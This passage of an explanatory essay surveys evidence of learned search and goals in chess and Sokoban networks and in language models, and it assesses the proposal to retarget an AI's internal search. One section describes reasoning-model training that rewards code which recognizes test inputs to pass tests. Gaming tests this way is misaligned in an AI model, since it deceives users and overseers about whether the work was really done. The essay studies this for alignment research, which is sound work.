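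The transformer also copied a flaw in its labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. As a result, the network could not tell a mate in three from a mate in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, and occasionally drew or lost a game it had practically won. The problem was that the labels did not show which winning move brought the end closer, but an observer might have concluded that winning was not the network's goal. The researchers worked around the problem by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions.

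Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did, but the strongest programs still use search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter transformer that learned from Leela's searches. Versions of Leela that combine this network with search outperformed elite tournament fields that included Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard list of chess programs. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that looking even one move ahead with a value network still beats a pure policy, and describes an attempt to train the policy to look ahead by itself. Finding out whether ordinary chess networks already look ahead internally requires studying their activations.

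*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives two reasons why copying a search is not ideal training for a player that will not search. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for such a player, and the player also reaches positions that seldom occur in the search's games. Miłosz et al. therefore trained the released Chessformer further, rewarding it for the results of games it played without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%.

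The gains came from puzzles that the original network had almost solved. It had ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, and further training often moved such a move to the top. But training recovered no move to which the old policy had given a probability below about 0.05. This kind of training reinforces only moves that the policy samples, so a very unlikely move may never be rewarded. The training was short and deliberately preserved the old policy's range of promising moves, so longer training with more exploration might recover others. The goal was always to win, so the experiment shows that old proposals can persist but didn't test whether an old goal would. Engineers who changed the reward would still face the same obstacle if the policy rarely proposed the moves that the new reward favors.

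### Written reasoning as search

A language model that reasons before it answers can also combine search with learned responses. Asked to repair a program, it might write down three possible changes, predict what each would do, reject two and make the third. The changes are the search's proposals, the predictions come from a transition model, and judgments such as "this would break the login page" come from an evaluator. If the language model can run tests on its code, an outside program does part of the evaluating.

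Not all written reasoning is search. A model that adds up a long column of numbers step by step uses the text to store intermediate results, not to compare options. Even a written comparison may not affect the model's choice if that choice was already settled. Researchers could check this by changing the written judgments and seeing whether the final choice changes too.

In AlphaZero, the selection rule determines how many visits each option receives, and the value estimate is a separate output that engineers can replace. A language model has no separate selection rule or value output. The same weights generate its proposals, predictions and judgments and determine how long it considers each option, so there is no obvious component to replace with one that has a better goal.

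As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, developers commonly train reasoning models in two stages. First they fine-tune a model on long examples of reasoning. This copies the procedure of a search, including its false starts and checks, whereas AlphaZero's policy copies only the resulting choice. Then they use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. In a simple version of this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem $x$, and each attempt $y$ changes the weights in the direction

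$$A(y)\sum_t \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of text in the attempt and $A(y)$ is the attempt's reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a repair, and two pass the tests. One of these fixes the fault, while the other adds code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, both passing attempts have $A = 0.5$. The sum covers every step of an attempt, so training reinforces both the step that proposes recognizing the test inputs and the step that judges this to be an acceptable solution. The model becomes more likely to propose the trick and to evaluate it as acceptable, and both tendencies remain when the grader is gone.

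Users may already be seeing something like this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

It is also unclear how much of a model's reasoning reinforcement learning creates. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes training reasoning models as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents reinforcement learning as eliciting abilities that pretraining has already produced. If this is right, most of a model's proposals come from the text it learned to predict, and reinforcement learning mainly changes which ones it uses. That could still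 give the model a wrong goal, since a model that already knows how to cheat on a test needs only a stronger tendency to do so.

### Reasoning without writing

A model can also solve some problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as the perplexity of the pretrained model falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced major mathematical results in 2026. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of pretrained models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning.

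Better pretraining thus lets a model do more of its work before it writes any text. The model may have stored good responses, as AlphaZero's policy network does, or it may compare options within its layers, and a correct answer is consistent with both. Either way, the model may not write down a judgment that an older model would have written, and editing the text will then no longer change that judgment.

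### Telling the proposals from the evaluator

The proposals and the evaluator can have different goals, even if training makes one copy the other. This can happen when engineers replace only one of them, or when the proposals come from another source, such as human games or internet text. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic learned different proxies even during the same training.

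Suppose again that a mouse has a policy network, a value network and an accurate transition model, and that the cheese has moved away from the corner. The mouse's behavior should depend on which network encodes the wrong goal and on how much the mouse searches.

| "Go to the corner" is in | No search | Extensive search | Extensive search with a corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposals | Corner | Cheese | Cheese |
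| The evaluator | Cheese | Corner | Cheese |
| Both | Corner | Corner | Cheese |

"Extensive" means enough simulations to try even the moves to which the policy gives the lowest probability. With fewer simulations, a mouse whose policy proposes the wrong moves might reach the cheese in mazes where the policy gave the right corridor a probability of 0.05, but run to the corner in mazes where it gave 0.001. Its failures would look erratic even though a single wrong goal caused them all.

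The simplest test is to vary the amount of search. If the mouse finds the cheese more often as it searches more, the fault is probably in the proposals. If it finds the cheese less often, the evaluator is a likely cause, but the tester also has to record where the mouse ends up. Hamrick and colleagues found that long searches can lower performance because of errors in the transition model, and a mouse with that problem would get lost instead of running to the corner. If the mouse goes to the corner regardless of how much it searches, the wrong goal is probably in both the proposals and the evaluator. AlphaZero's loop should tend to produce this result, because each round of training makes the proposals favor the actions that the evaluator rates highly.

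For a language model, the corresponding test compares its immediate answers with those it gives after long reasoning. If it cheats on the programming tests only when it answers immediately, it is using its written judgments to correct bad proposals. If it cheats only after long reasoning, it is using them to approve tricks that it would not have used immediately. Developers can't replace the model's own evaluator, but they can generate many answers and have an outside program with the right goal choose among them. This works only if at least one of the answers is good. When each attempt has a 5% chance of being honest, 100 attempts will almost certainly include an honest one, but when the chance is 0.1%, they will include one less than 10% of the time.

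## Evidence of search and goals inside trained networks

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search, so they know which part proposes moves and which part evaluates positions. If training produces a search that nobody wrote, researchers have to look for it in the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They also have to find out whether a separate part of the network represents its goal, because a network could plan well without having an evaluator that can be replaced. The most complete answers so far come from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

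### The Sokoban network

The player in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Standard levels are 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. In the most closely studied version, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

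In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC(3,3) on this game. It has three layers, which run three times before each move, so every move gets nine layers of computation. The network keeps its internal state from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. A layer updates a square mainly from the values on that square and its neighbors, so information spreads roughly one square at a time.

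The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search or transition model. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent built to simulate future moves. Its solve rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points when levels had seven boxes instead of four.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, in part by testing whether extra thinking time helps. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps in a newly trained copy of the network. With the extra steps, the agent newly solved 6.87% of levels but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them.

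The agent often walks in a small circle before it touches a box, even though every step lowers its score. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the agent circles to gain computing time.

### Reading future moves from activations

Researchers use probes to see what the network computes during this time. Probes are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes that take the activations for one square and predict which way, if any, the agent will next push a box off that square. Probes given only the picture of the level did much worse, so the network must have computed the answer instead of just passing on its input. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes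 appeared to grow from both ends, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle.

In the other probing study, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Successful prediction does not prove that the network uses the information, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning* edited the activations in 200 levels, made from 25 designs, where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. On the squares of the short path, it added the pattern that its probe associated with "the agent will never step here". On the first square of the long path, it added the pattern for moving that way. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

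On harder levels, edits with the box probe produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked without creating an obvious dead end. The edits changed the agent's plan, but once they stopped, it usually abandoned the imposed route and computed a better way to solve the level.

Finding such structures is still hard to automate. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the earlier results. On average, the teams rediscovered 75.8% of the main findings, but they missed that the network plans from both ends, and they had trouble changing its behavior through edits.

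### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. They call 59 of the network's 96 channels path channels: 20 represent future box movements, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. A high value on a square in a "right" box channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

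Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network constructs it. Let $p_d(x)$ be the value for pushing a box in direction $d$ from square $x$, and let $x+d$ be the next square in that direction. If we leave out the layers and gates, each update does roughly this:

$$p_d(x) \leftarrow g\Big[\,e_d(x) + \alpha\big(p_d(x-d) + p_d(x+d)\big) + \beta\, t_d(x) - \gamma \sum_{d' \neq d} p_{d'}(x)\Big]$$

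The function $g$ keeps the values within bounds. The term $e_d(x)$ comes from the picture. It starts the routes by raising values near boxes and targets, and it is negative where a wall blocks the way.

The terms with $\alpha$ extend a route in a straight line. The network extends the route forward from the box because if the agent will push a box right from one square, the box arrives on the next square, where the agent can push it right again. The network also works backward from the target. To push a box right from a given square, the agent first has to get the box there, possibly by pushing it right from the square before. Suppose a target lies six squares to the right of a box, so the solution needs six pushes. The picture starts with the first and last pushes. One update adds the second and fifth, and another adds the third and fourth, which completes the route.

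The term $t_d(x)$ extends routes around corners. Its weight $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so the network tends to continue straight and turn only when it has to.

When a route runs into a wall, the value at its end becomes negative. The same weights that extend routes then carry the negative value back along the route, which erases the route. In one large level, the route from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value weakened this branch until another branch took over at an earlier junction and led to the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, on squares where a negative neighbor had apparently just weakened a route. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels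 that store the next ten or so moves.

The last term makes different directions on the same square suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. After the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition applies only to the channels for the near future, so the other channels can store a later push across a square that another box has to cross first.

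The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four separately trained networks developed the same main mechanisms, so this planning procedure was not specific to one training run.

### Disabling, steering and strengthening the plan

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute their values from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

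The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The table compares the success rates of these edits with those of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
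| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

Agent channels have less influence because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. An 88.1% success rate means the researchers can reliably change the agent's next step, but not necessarily give it a new goal. An agent that takes a different step may still be trying to put the boxes on the targets.

Another edit let the network plan longer routes. The network could solve one level at 20 by 20 squares but not a 40 by 40 version, because the values along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the internal state by a constant kept the values high for longer, and the network solved the larger level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Either way, the edit improved the network's planning without changing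 its goal, whereas retargeting requires changing the goal while preserving the ability to plan.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the network they studied is one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both internal search and an explicit objective.

There is good evidence that the network does a kind of search. It extends several partial routes, erases the ones that fail and selects among the rest. The weights that extend routes also serve as part of a transition model because they encode where each push moves a box. But *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. The researchers looked for values that a search would use to compare plans, but found none.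 The thinking time a level needed also correlated poorly with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it.

The later study supplies some of the missing evidence by showing two routes active at once and identifying the weights that select between them. However, the directions compete on individual squares, and the researchers did not find a part of the network that compares the total reward of complete solutions. The agent occasionally fails in a way consistent with this. In one level, it repeatedly pushed a box onto a target, then removed it and put a second box on the same target.

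The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path values to a value function, because targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network selects the path with the strongest value. They also point out that these values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path values do not fall as a route gets longer.

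To show this, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's internal state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were missing two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network selects whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest route, since it has the fewest squares to fill in.

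This does not establish that the network learned a different goal from the one in the reward. Breadth-first search also finds the shortest route without scoring its length, because it explores nearer squares before farther ones. An engineer who uses it still wants short routes, and has built that preference into the order of the search. The Sokoban network may have handled the step penalty in the same way. The planted routes show that the network's search and the reward can favor different routes, but the researchers had to construct an internal state that may never arise in play.

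Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is therefore reasonable if local competition between routes counts as search and the path values count as an objective. On a stricter reading of the definition, it is doubtful that either counts. In either case, the network had learned to do what its designers intended, so it is not an example of a mesa-optimizer with a harmful goal.

### Where the Sokoban network keeps its goal

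An engineer who wants the network to pursue a different goal would naturally start with the targets, because the network builds half of every route starting from them. The targets appear in the input image as squares of a particular color, and several channels then mark their positions. One of these channels matches the true positions almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 97.8 out of 100.

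The engineer could edit this channel to mark a different square. If the edit worked, the agent would push a box there, but only because the network had false information about where the target was. Its goal would still be to put boxes on targets. The edit might not work, because every layer receives the picture again each time it runs, and the picture would still show the target in its old place.

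A more ambitious edit would change the weights that process the picture, so that routes start from objects of another color. The engineer would also have to change the weights that stop routes at targets, or routes might run past their new destination. If these changes worked together, the network might push boxes to a new kind of object, which would be retargeting in a narrow sense. The experiments described above changed moves, routes and planning range, but did not include this edit.

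In these studies, the closest thing to editing the agent's destination was editing activations with a probe for the target that the agent will fill next. These edits had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time on average, or 13.2% in the best case. The network may still have a separate record of the next target. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, which makes edits less effective.

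Other goals would be harder to install. If the engineer wanted the agent to keep the boxes apart or leave a corridor clear, no object in the picture would mark where the routes should begin. Reversing the sign of the target weights might make the routes avoid the targets, but it would not give the boxes another destination. The preference for short routes also has no separate location in the network, so an engineer who wanted long routes would have to change how routes spread, and might destroy the network's ability to find any routes.

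The value output can't be used to retarget the network because, like the critic in Langosco and colleagues' agents, it plays no part in choosing moves. The network seems to compute it by counting the squares on the planned path.

Researchers can therefore describe in detail how this network plans, and roughly where its goal enters, but they have not found an evaluator that they could swap for another. Their description of the planning is also incomplete, because they cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

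### Looking ahead in chess

The policy network of the chess program Leela is much larger. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that, like AlphaZero's, it learned to copy a tree search. The network could have learned only which moves the search tends to choose, or it could have learned to do some of the lookahead itself.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network looks ahead when its tree search is switched off. They used a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one example, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should compute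 something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

The researchers used activation patching, which measures how much a network relies on a particular set of activations. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position that called for a different move, then copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the activations of the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that remained after also excluding the square that differed between the positions and the square where the first move lands, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

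Jenner and colleagues also found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Other components follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move, and appear to compute what a piece could do from its future square. A probe identified the landing square of the second move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network.

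These experiments are evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which search would require. The researchers also chose difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often the network uses it. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

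The study does not locate a goal either. It shows where the network represents a future rook move, but not where it represents checkmate as good. An engineer who wanted the network to lose on purpose, or to protect its knights above all else, would not learn from these results which weights to change.

### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but some texts, such as rhyming couplets, are hard to write without thinking ahead. The second line should make sense and also end in a word that rhymes with the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a more readable approximation of the model. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the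 researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted an unrelated word, the model could also write a line that led up to it.

Having two candidate words active at once doesn't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results, though it looks like the beginning of a search. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers examined, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

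Many models may instead rhyme without a plan, by writing most of the second line and then using the rhyme word in the first line to choose an ending. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this possibility in models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and it did so better in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In that model, control over the rhyme passed from the rhyme word in the first line to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) accounted for about 90% of the transfer. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme continued to depend on the word in the first line.

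A study that used only probes would have reported planning in all of these models, but activations can contain information about future tokens for other reasons. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions the "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which features a model computes for the current token also happen to be useful for later ones. The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which examined a Llama and a Qwen model as they generated random sequences. Activations in almost every layer predicted upcoming tokens, but they predicted tokens further ahead much less well. The predictions improved as more of the sequence accumulated in the context, which may be because a plan became firmer, as the paper suggests, or because the sequence became easier to predict.

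Even a rhyme word that controls the line is a modest kind of goal, since it lasts for one line and comes from a couplet the user asked for. Replacing the word redirects the sentence, much as editing a route redirects the Sokoban agent for a few steps. Neither edit shows whether the model has a longer-lasting objective, or where in the network one would be.

### Can a network of fixed depth search?

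Millidge argued in 2022 that networks with a fixed number of layers are poorly suited to search. A search program repeats the same step until it has examined enough plans. A fixed-depth network passes its input through each layer once, so it has to learn the step again in every layer that uses it, and it can't run more steps for a hard problem than for an easy one.

The Sokoban results partly support this argument, because the network with the best evidence of search can reuse its layers. In the simplified picture above, a route grows by one square at each end per update, so nine updates could complete a route of about 20 squares. A feedforward network with nine such layers would have to stop there and start over on the next move, but the recurrent network can continue where it left off.

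However, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also describes plans forming in a feedforward network, a ResNet with nine blocks of layers. A probe read future box movements from its activations about as well as from those of the recurrent network. The plan took shape over the early and middle layers and, as expected, did not improve from one move to the next. After the same amount of training, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 76.6%. The probing results do not show how the ResNet arrives at its plans, which could come from a short search or from learned responses to familiar layouts.

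Guez and colleagues found that their network didn't need to reuse layers within a move. A version with nine different layers learned more slowly than the version that runs three layers three times, but it eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the three-layer version. Both versions kept their internal state between moves, so this result doesn't show that a network could work without memory.

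Leela's policy network has a fixed depth and no memory, yet in some positions it looks at least two of its own moves ahead. Fixed depth therefore allows some look-ahead but limits how many steps can follow in sequence, each depending on the last. It limits the number of options less, because a layer can process many squares or moves at once. The Sokoban network, for instance, extends routes for several boxes at the same time. A language model can perform more sequential steps when it reasons in writing, since each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all its layers.

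### From one game to any goal

The proposal to retarget an AI's search depends on something like a general-purpose search, which would take a description of almost any goal and find a plan for it. The procedures in these game networks are much narrower, and neither network's procedures would be useful in the other's game. The extension weights in the Sokoban network encode the effect of pushing a box one square, and the components in the chess network follow the moves of particular pieces.

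Signs of planning also appear in a few other settings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* reports that a DRC network also plans in Mini PacMan, but leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent, model-free agents to survive in a large world with food, water and predators, where they could see only a small area at a time. The agents first explored widely and then returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. This behavior shows memory and a consistent balance between several needs, but a learned rule for rating remembered places could produce both without comparing any plans.

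Training also put little pressure on the Sokoban and chess networks to keep the goal separate from the means of reaching it, because the goal never changed. In Sokoban it is always to put boxes on targets, and in chess it is always to win, so a network can build the goal into the same weights that find the routes or moves. Language models have to follow many different instructions, so they might benefit more from a planner that takes its goal as an input. The couplet experiments cannot show whether they have one, because the goal in every prompt is to write a line that rhymes.

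## The proposal to retarget an internal search

If an AI did develop a search that accepts almost any goal, engineers could replace a wrong goal with a better one without reducing the AI's abilities. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes doing this in three steps. First, engineers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what a network computes, to find the AI's own concept of the goal they want it to pursue. Next, they would find its internal search. Finally, they would rewire the search or set its input so that the search targets that concept.

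Suppose a mouse searches for routes to the corner, but some features in its network represent where the cheese is. Engineers would connect those features to the part of the search that receives the goal. The mouse would then use what it has learned about walls and routes to reach the cheese.

### What the proposal assumes and promises

Wentworth assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds that learn about the same world arrive at similar concepts. An advanced AI would then have a concept of some suitable target, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). He also assumes that Hubinger and colleagues' argument for mesa-optimization is right, and that training produces a search general enough to accept a new goal.

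Wentworth claims that if both assumptions hold, retargeting completely removes the inner alignment problem. This is the problem that a model may learn a goal other than the one its developers trained it for, as the CoinRun agents did. If engineers can set the goal directly, the proxy goal that training produced no longer matters.

The proposal does not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good goal for an AI to pursue. Wentworth would not trust retargeting with a superintelligence, because even a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. The target should therefore do limited harm if it is slightly wrong. The AI also has to be competent enough to keep the same target when its understanding of the world changes.

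Wentworth also expects some practical complications. The AI may have no ready-made concept of the target, so engineers might have to describe it in terms of the AI's other concepts. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". Engineers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming, so that the AI never becomes capable with the wrong goal.

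### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

Many readers misunderstood what kind of search the proposal requires, so Wentworth wrote a second post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). It defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan to achieve or solve it. People can evidently do this. Wentworth's example is a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague did most of these tasks only once, so practice at each one cannot explain the results.

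Wentworth's argument that training will produce such a search starts from compactness. A solution that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more possible networks implement it. Suppose a solution works only if each parameter it needs lies within a particular tenth of its range. Then a fraction $10^{-100}$ of possible networks implement a solution that needs 100 parameters, and $10^{-110}$ implement one that needs 110. A randomly chosen network would be ten billion times as likely to implement the more compact solution. If training also tends to find compact solutions and the tasks vary enough, it should be more likely to produce one general search than many specialized procedures.

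A search can also call itself to solve subproblems. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco and extend them. Finding each shorter route is the same kind of problem, so the same procedure can solve it if it accepts different end points. Even a system with a single final goal would therefore benefit from a search that accepts many goals.

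The remaining difficulty is that efficient search needs heuristics, and a heuristic that helps with one task may be useless for another. Wentworth argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time should choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the movies. In a maze, knowing that a corridor is a dead end helps with every goal outside that corridor.

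There are also general methods for producing new heuristics. In problem relaxation, the planner ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, if the mouse ignores the walls, it can easily compute each square's distance to the cheese and then explore the closest squares first.

This definition of search is broader than comparing plans against a goal. Critics pointed out that it seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations directly without comparing candidate solutions. The definition could also include a network that takes in a maze and a goal square and outputs a move without tracing any routes. Engineers could retarget that network by changing its input, although it is an amortized policy. The proposal requires a goal that the planning process receives as a separate input, and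 search is one reason to expect a network to have such a goal.

### Does gradient descent favor search?

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the argument that gradient descent favors search because search is compact. A short program can take extremely long to run. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed, with perhaps 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications in each, so any computation used to compare options is unavailable for producing a better response directly. Vendrov therefore expects training to find something closer to a large collection of heuristics.

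Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where stored responses don't help. Sokoban fits this exception, since small changes to a level can require a completely different solution. The Sokoban network is therefore weak evidence that search will develop in tasks where familiar patterns usually suffice.

After reading Wentworth's second post, Vendrov became substantially more willing to expect searches similar to A*. Vendrov found it a strong argument that general methods exist for producing heuristics, because heuristics make search much more efficient. But Vendrov thought the benefit of searches that call themselves applied mainly to recurrent networks, which can reuse the same weights. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that a search would be much less compact in a transformer, which can't reuse its layers within one pass.

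Vendrov continued to reject the claim that training favors short descriptions, arguing that gradient descent finds networks that generalize because it favors small weights, and that a network with small weights may have no short description. Vendrov also argued that if most of GPT-3's parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink it to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but at the time they could only about halve it before performance dropped sharply. Another commenter replied that the free directions may be combinations of many parameters, in which case no individual parameter could be removed. The same commenter had mathematical results suggesting that a preference for small weights might amount to a preference for simplicity. Neither commenter settled how strongly real training favors a general search.

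### A heuristic for the wrong corner

Even if a search accepts a new goal, its heuristic may still guide it towards the old one. A* shows what this costs. The algorithm gives every square $n$ it discovers the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to $n$, and the heuristic $h(n)$ estimates how many more it will take to reach the goal. A* repeatedly expands the square with the lowest $f$, which means that it examines the square's neighbors, and it stops when it selects the goal. As Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, explain, A* is certain to find a shortest route if $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance.

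Suppose a mouse starts at (3,3), the center of an open 5-by-5 grid, and can move one square up, down, left or right. The goal used to be at (5,5). Engineers move it to (1,1), but $h$ still measures the distance to (5,5). The squares then have these values of $f$:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 (old goal) |
| y = 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
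| y = 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 (start) | 4 | 4 |
| y = 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| y = 1 | 12 (new goal) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The new goal has the highest score on the grid. It is 4 moves from the start, and $h$ adds another 8 because (1,1) is 8 moves from the old goal. A* therefore expands all 24 other squares before it selects the new goal. If $h$ measures the distance to (1,1) instead, the nine squares from the start to the new goal, including both, score 4 and the rest score at least 6. A* then expands 4 to 8 squares before the goal, depending on how it breaks ties. With no heuristic ($h = 0$), it would expand between 21 and 24, so the old heuristic is no better than the worst case without one.

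Given enough time, the mouse would still find a shortest route to the new goal. Although $h$ is wrong, it never changes by more than 1 from one square to the next, so A* won't return a longer route. But if the mouse has time for only nine expansions, which is always enough with the right heuristic, the old heuristic makes it spend all nine on the squares between (3,3) and (5,5). If the mouse then heads for the square with the lowest $h$, it walks to the old goal, even though its search stores the new one.

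Relaxation avoids this if the search computes its heuristic from the current goal. Without walls, the distance from $(x,y)$ to a goal at $(x_G,y_G)$ is

$$h(x,y) = |x-x_G| + |y-y_G|$$

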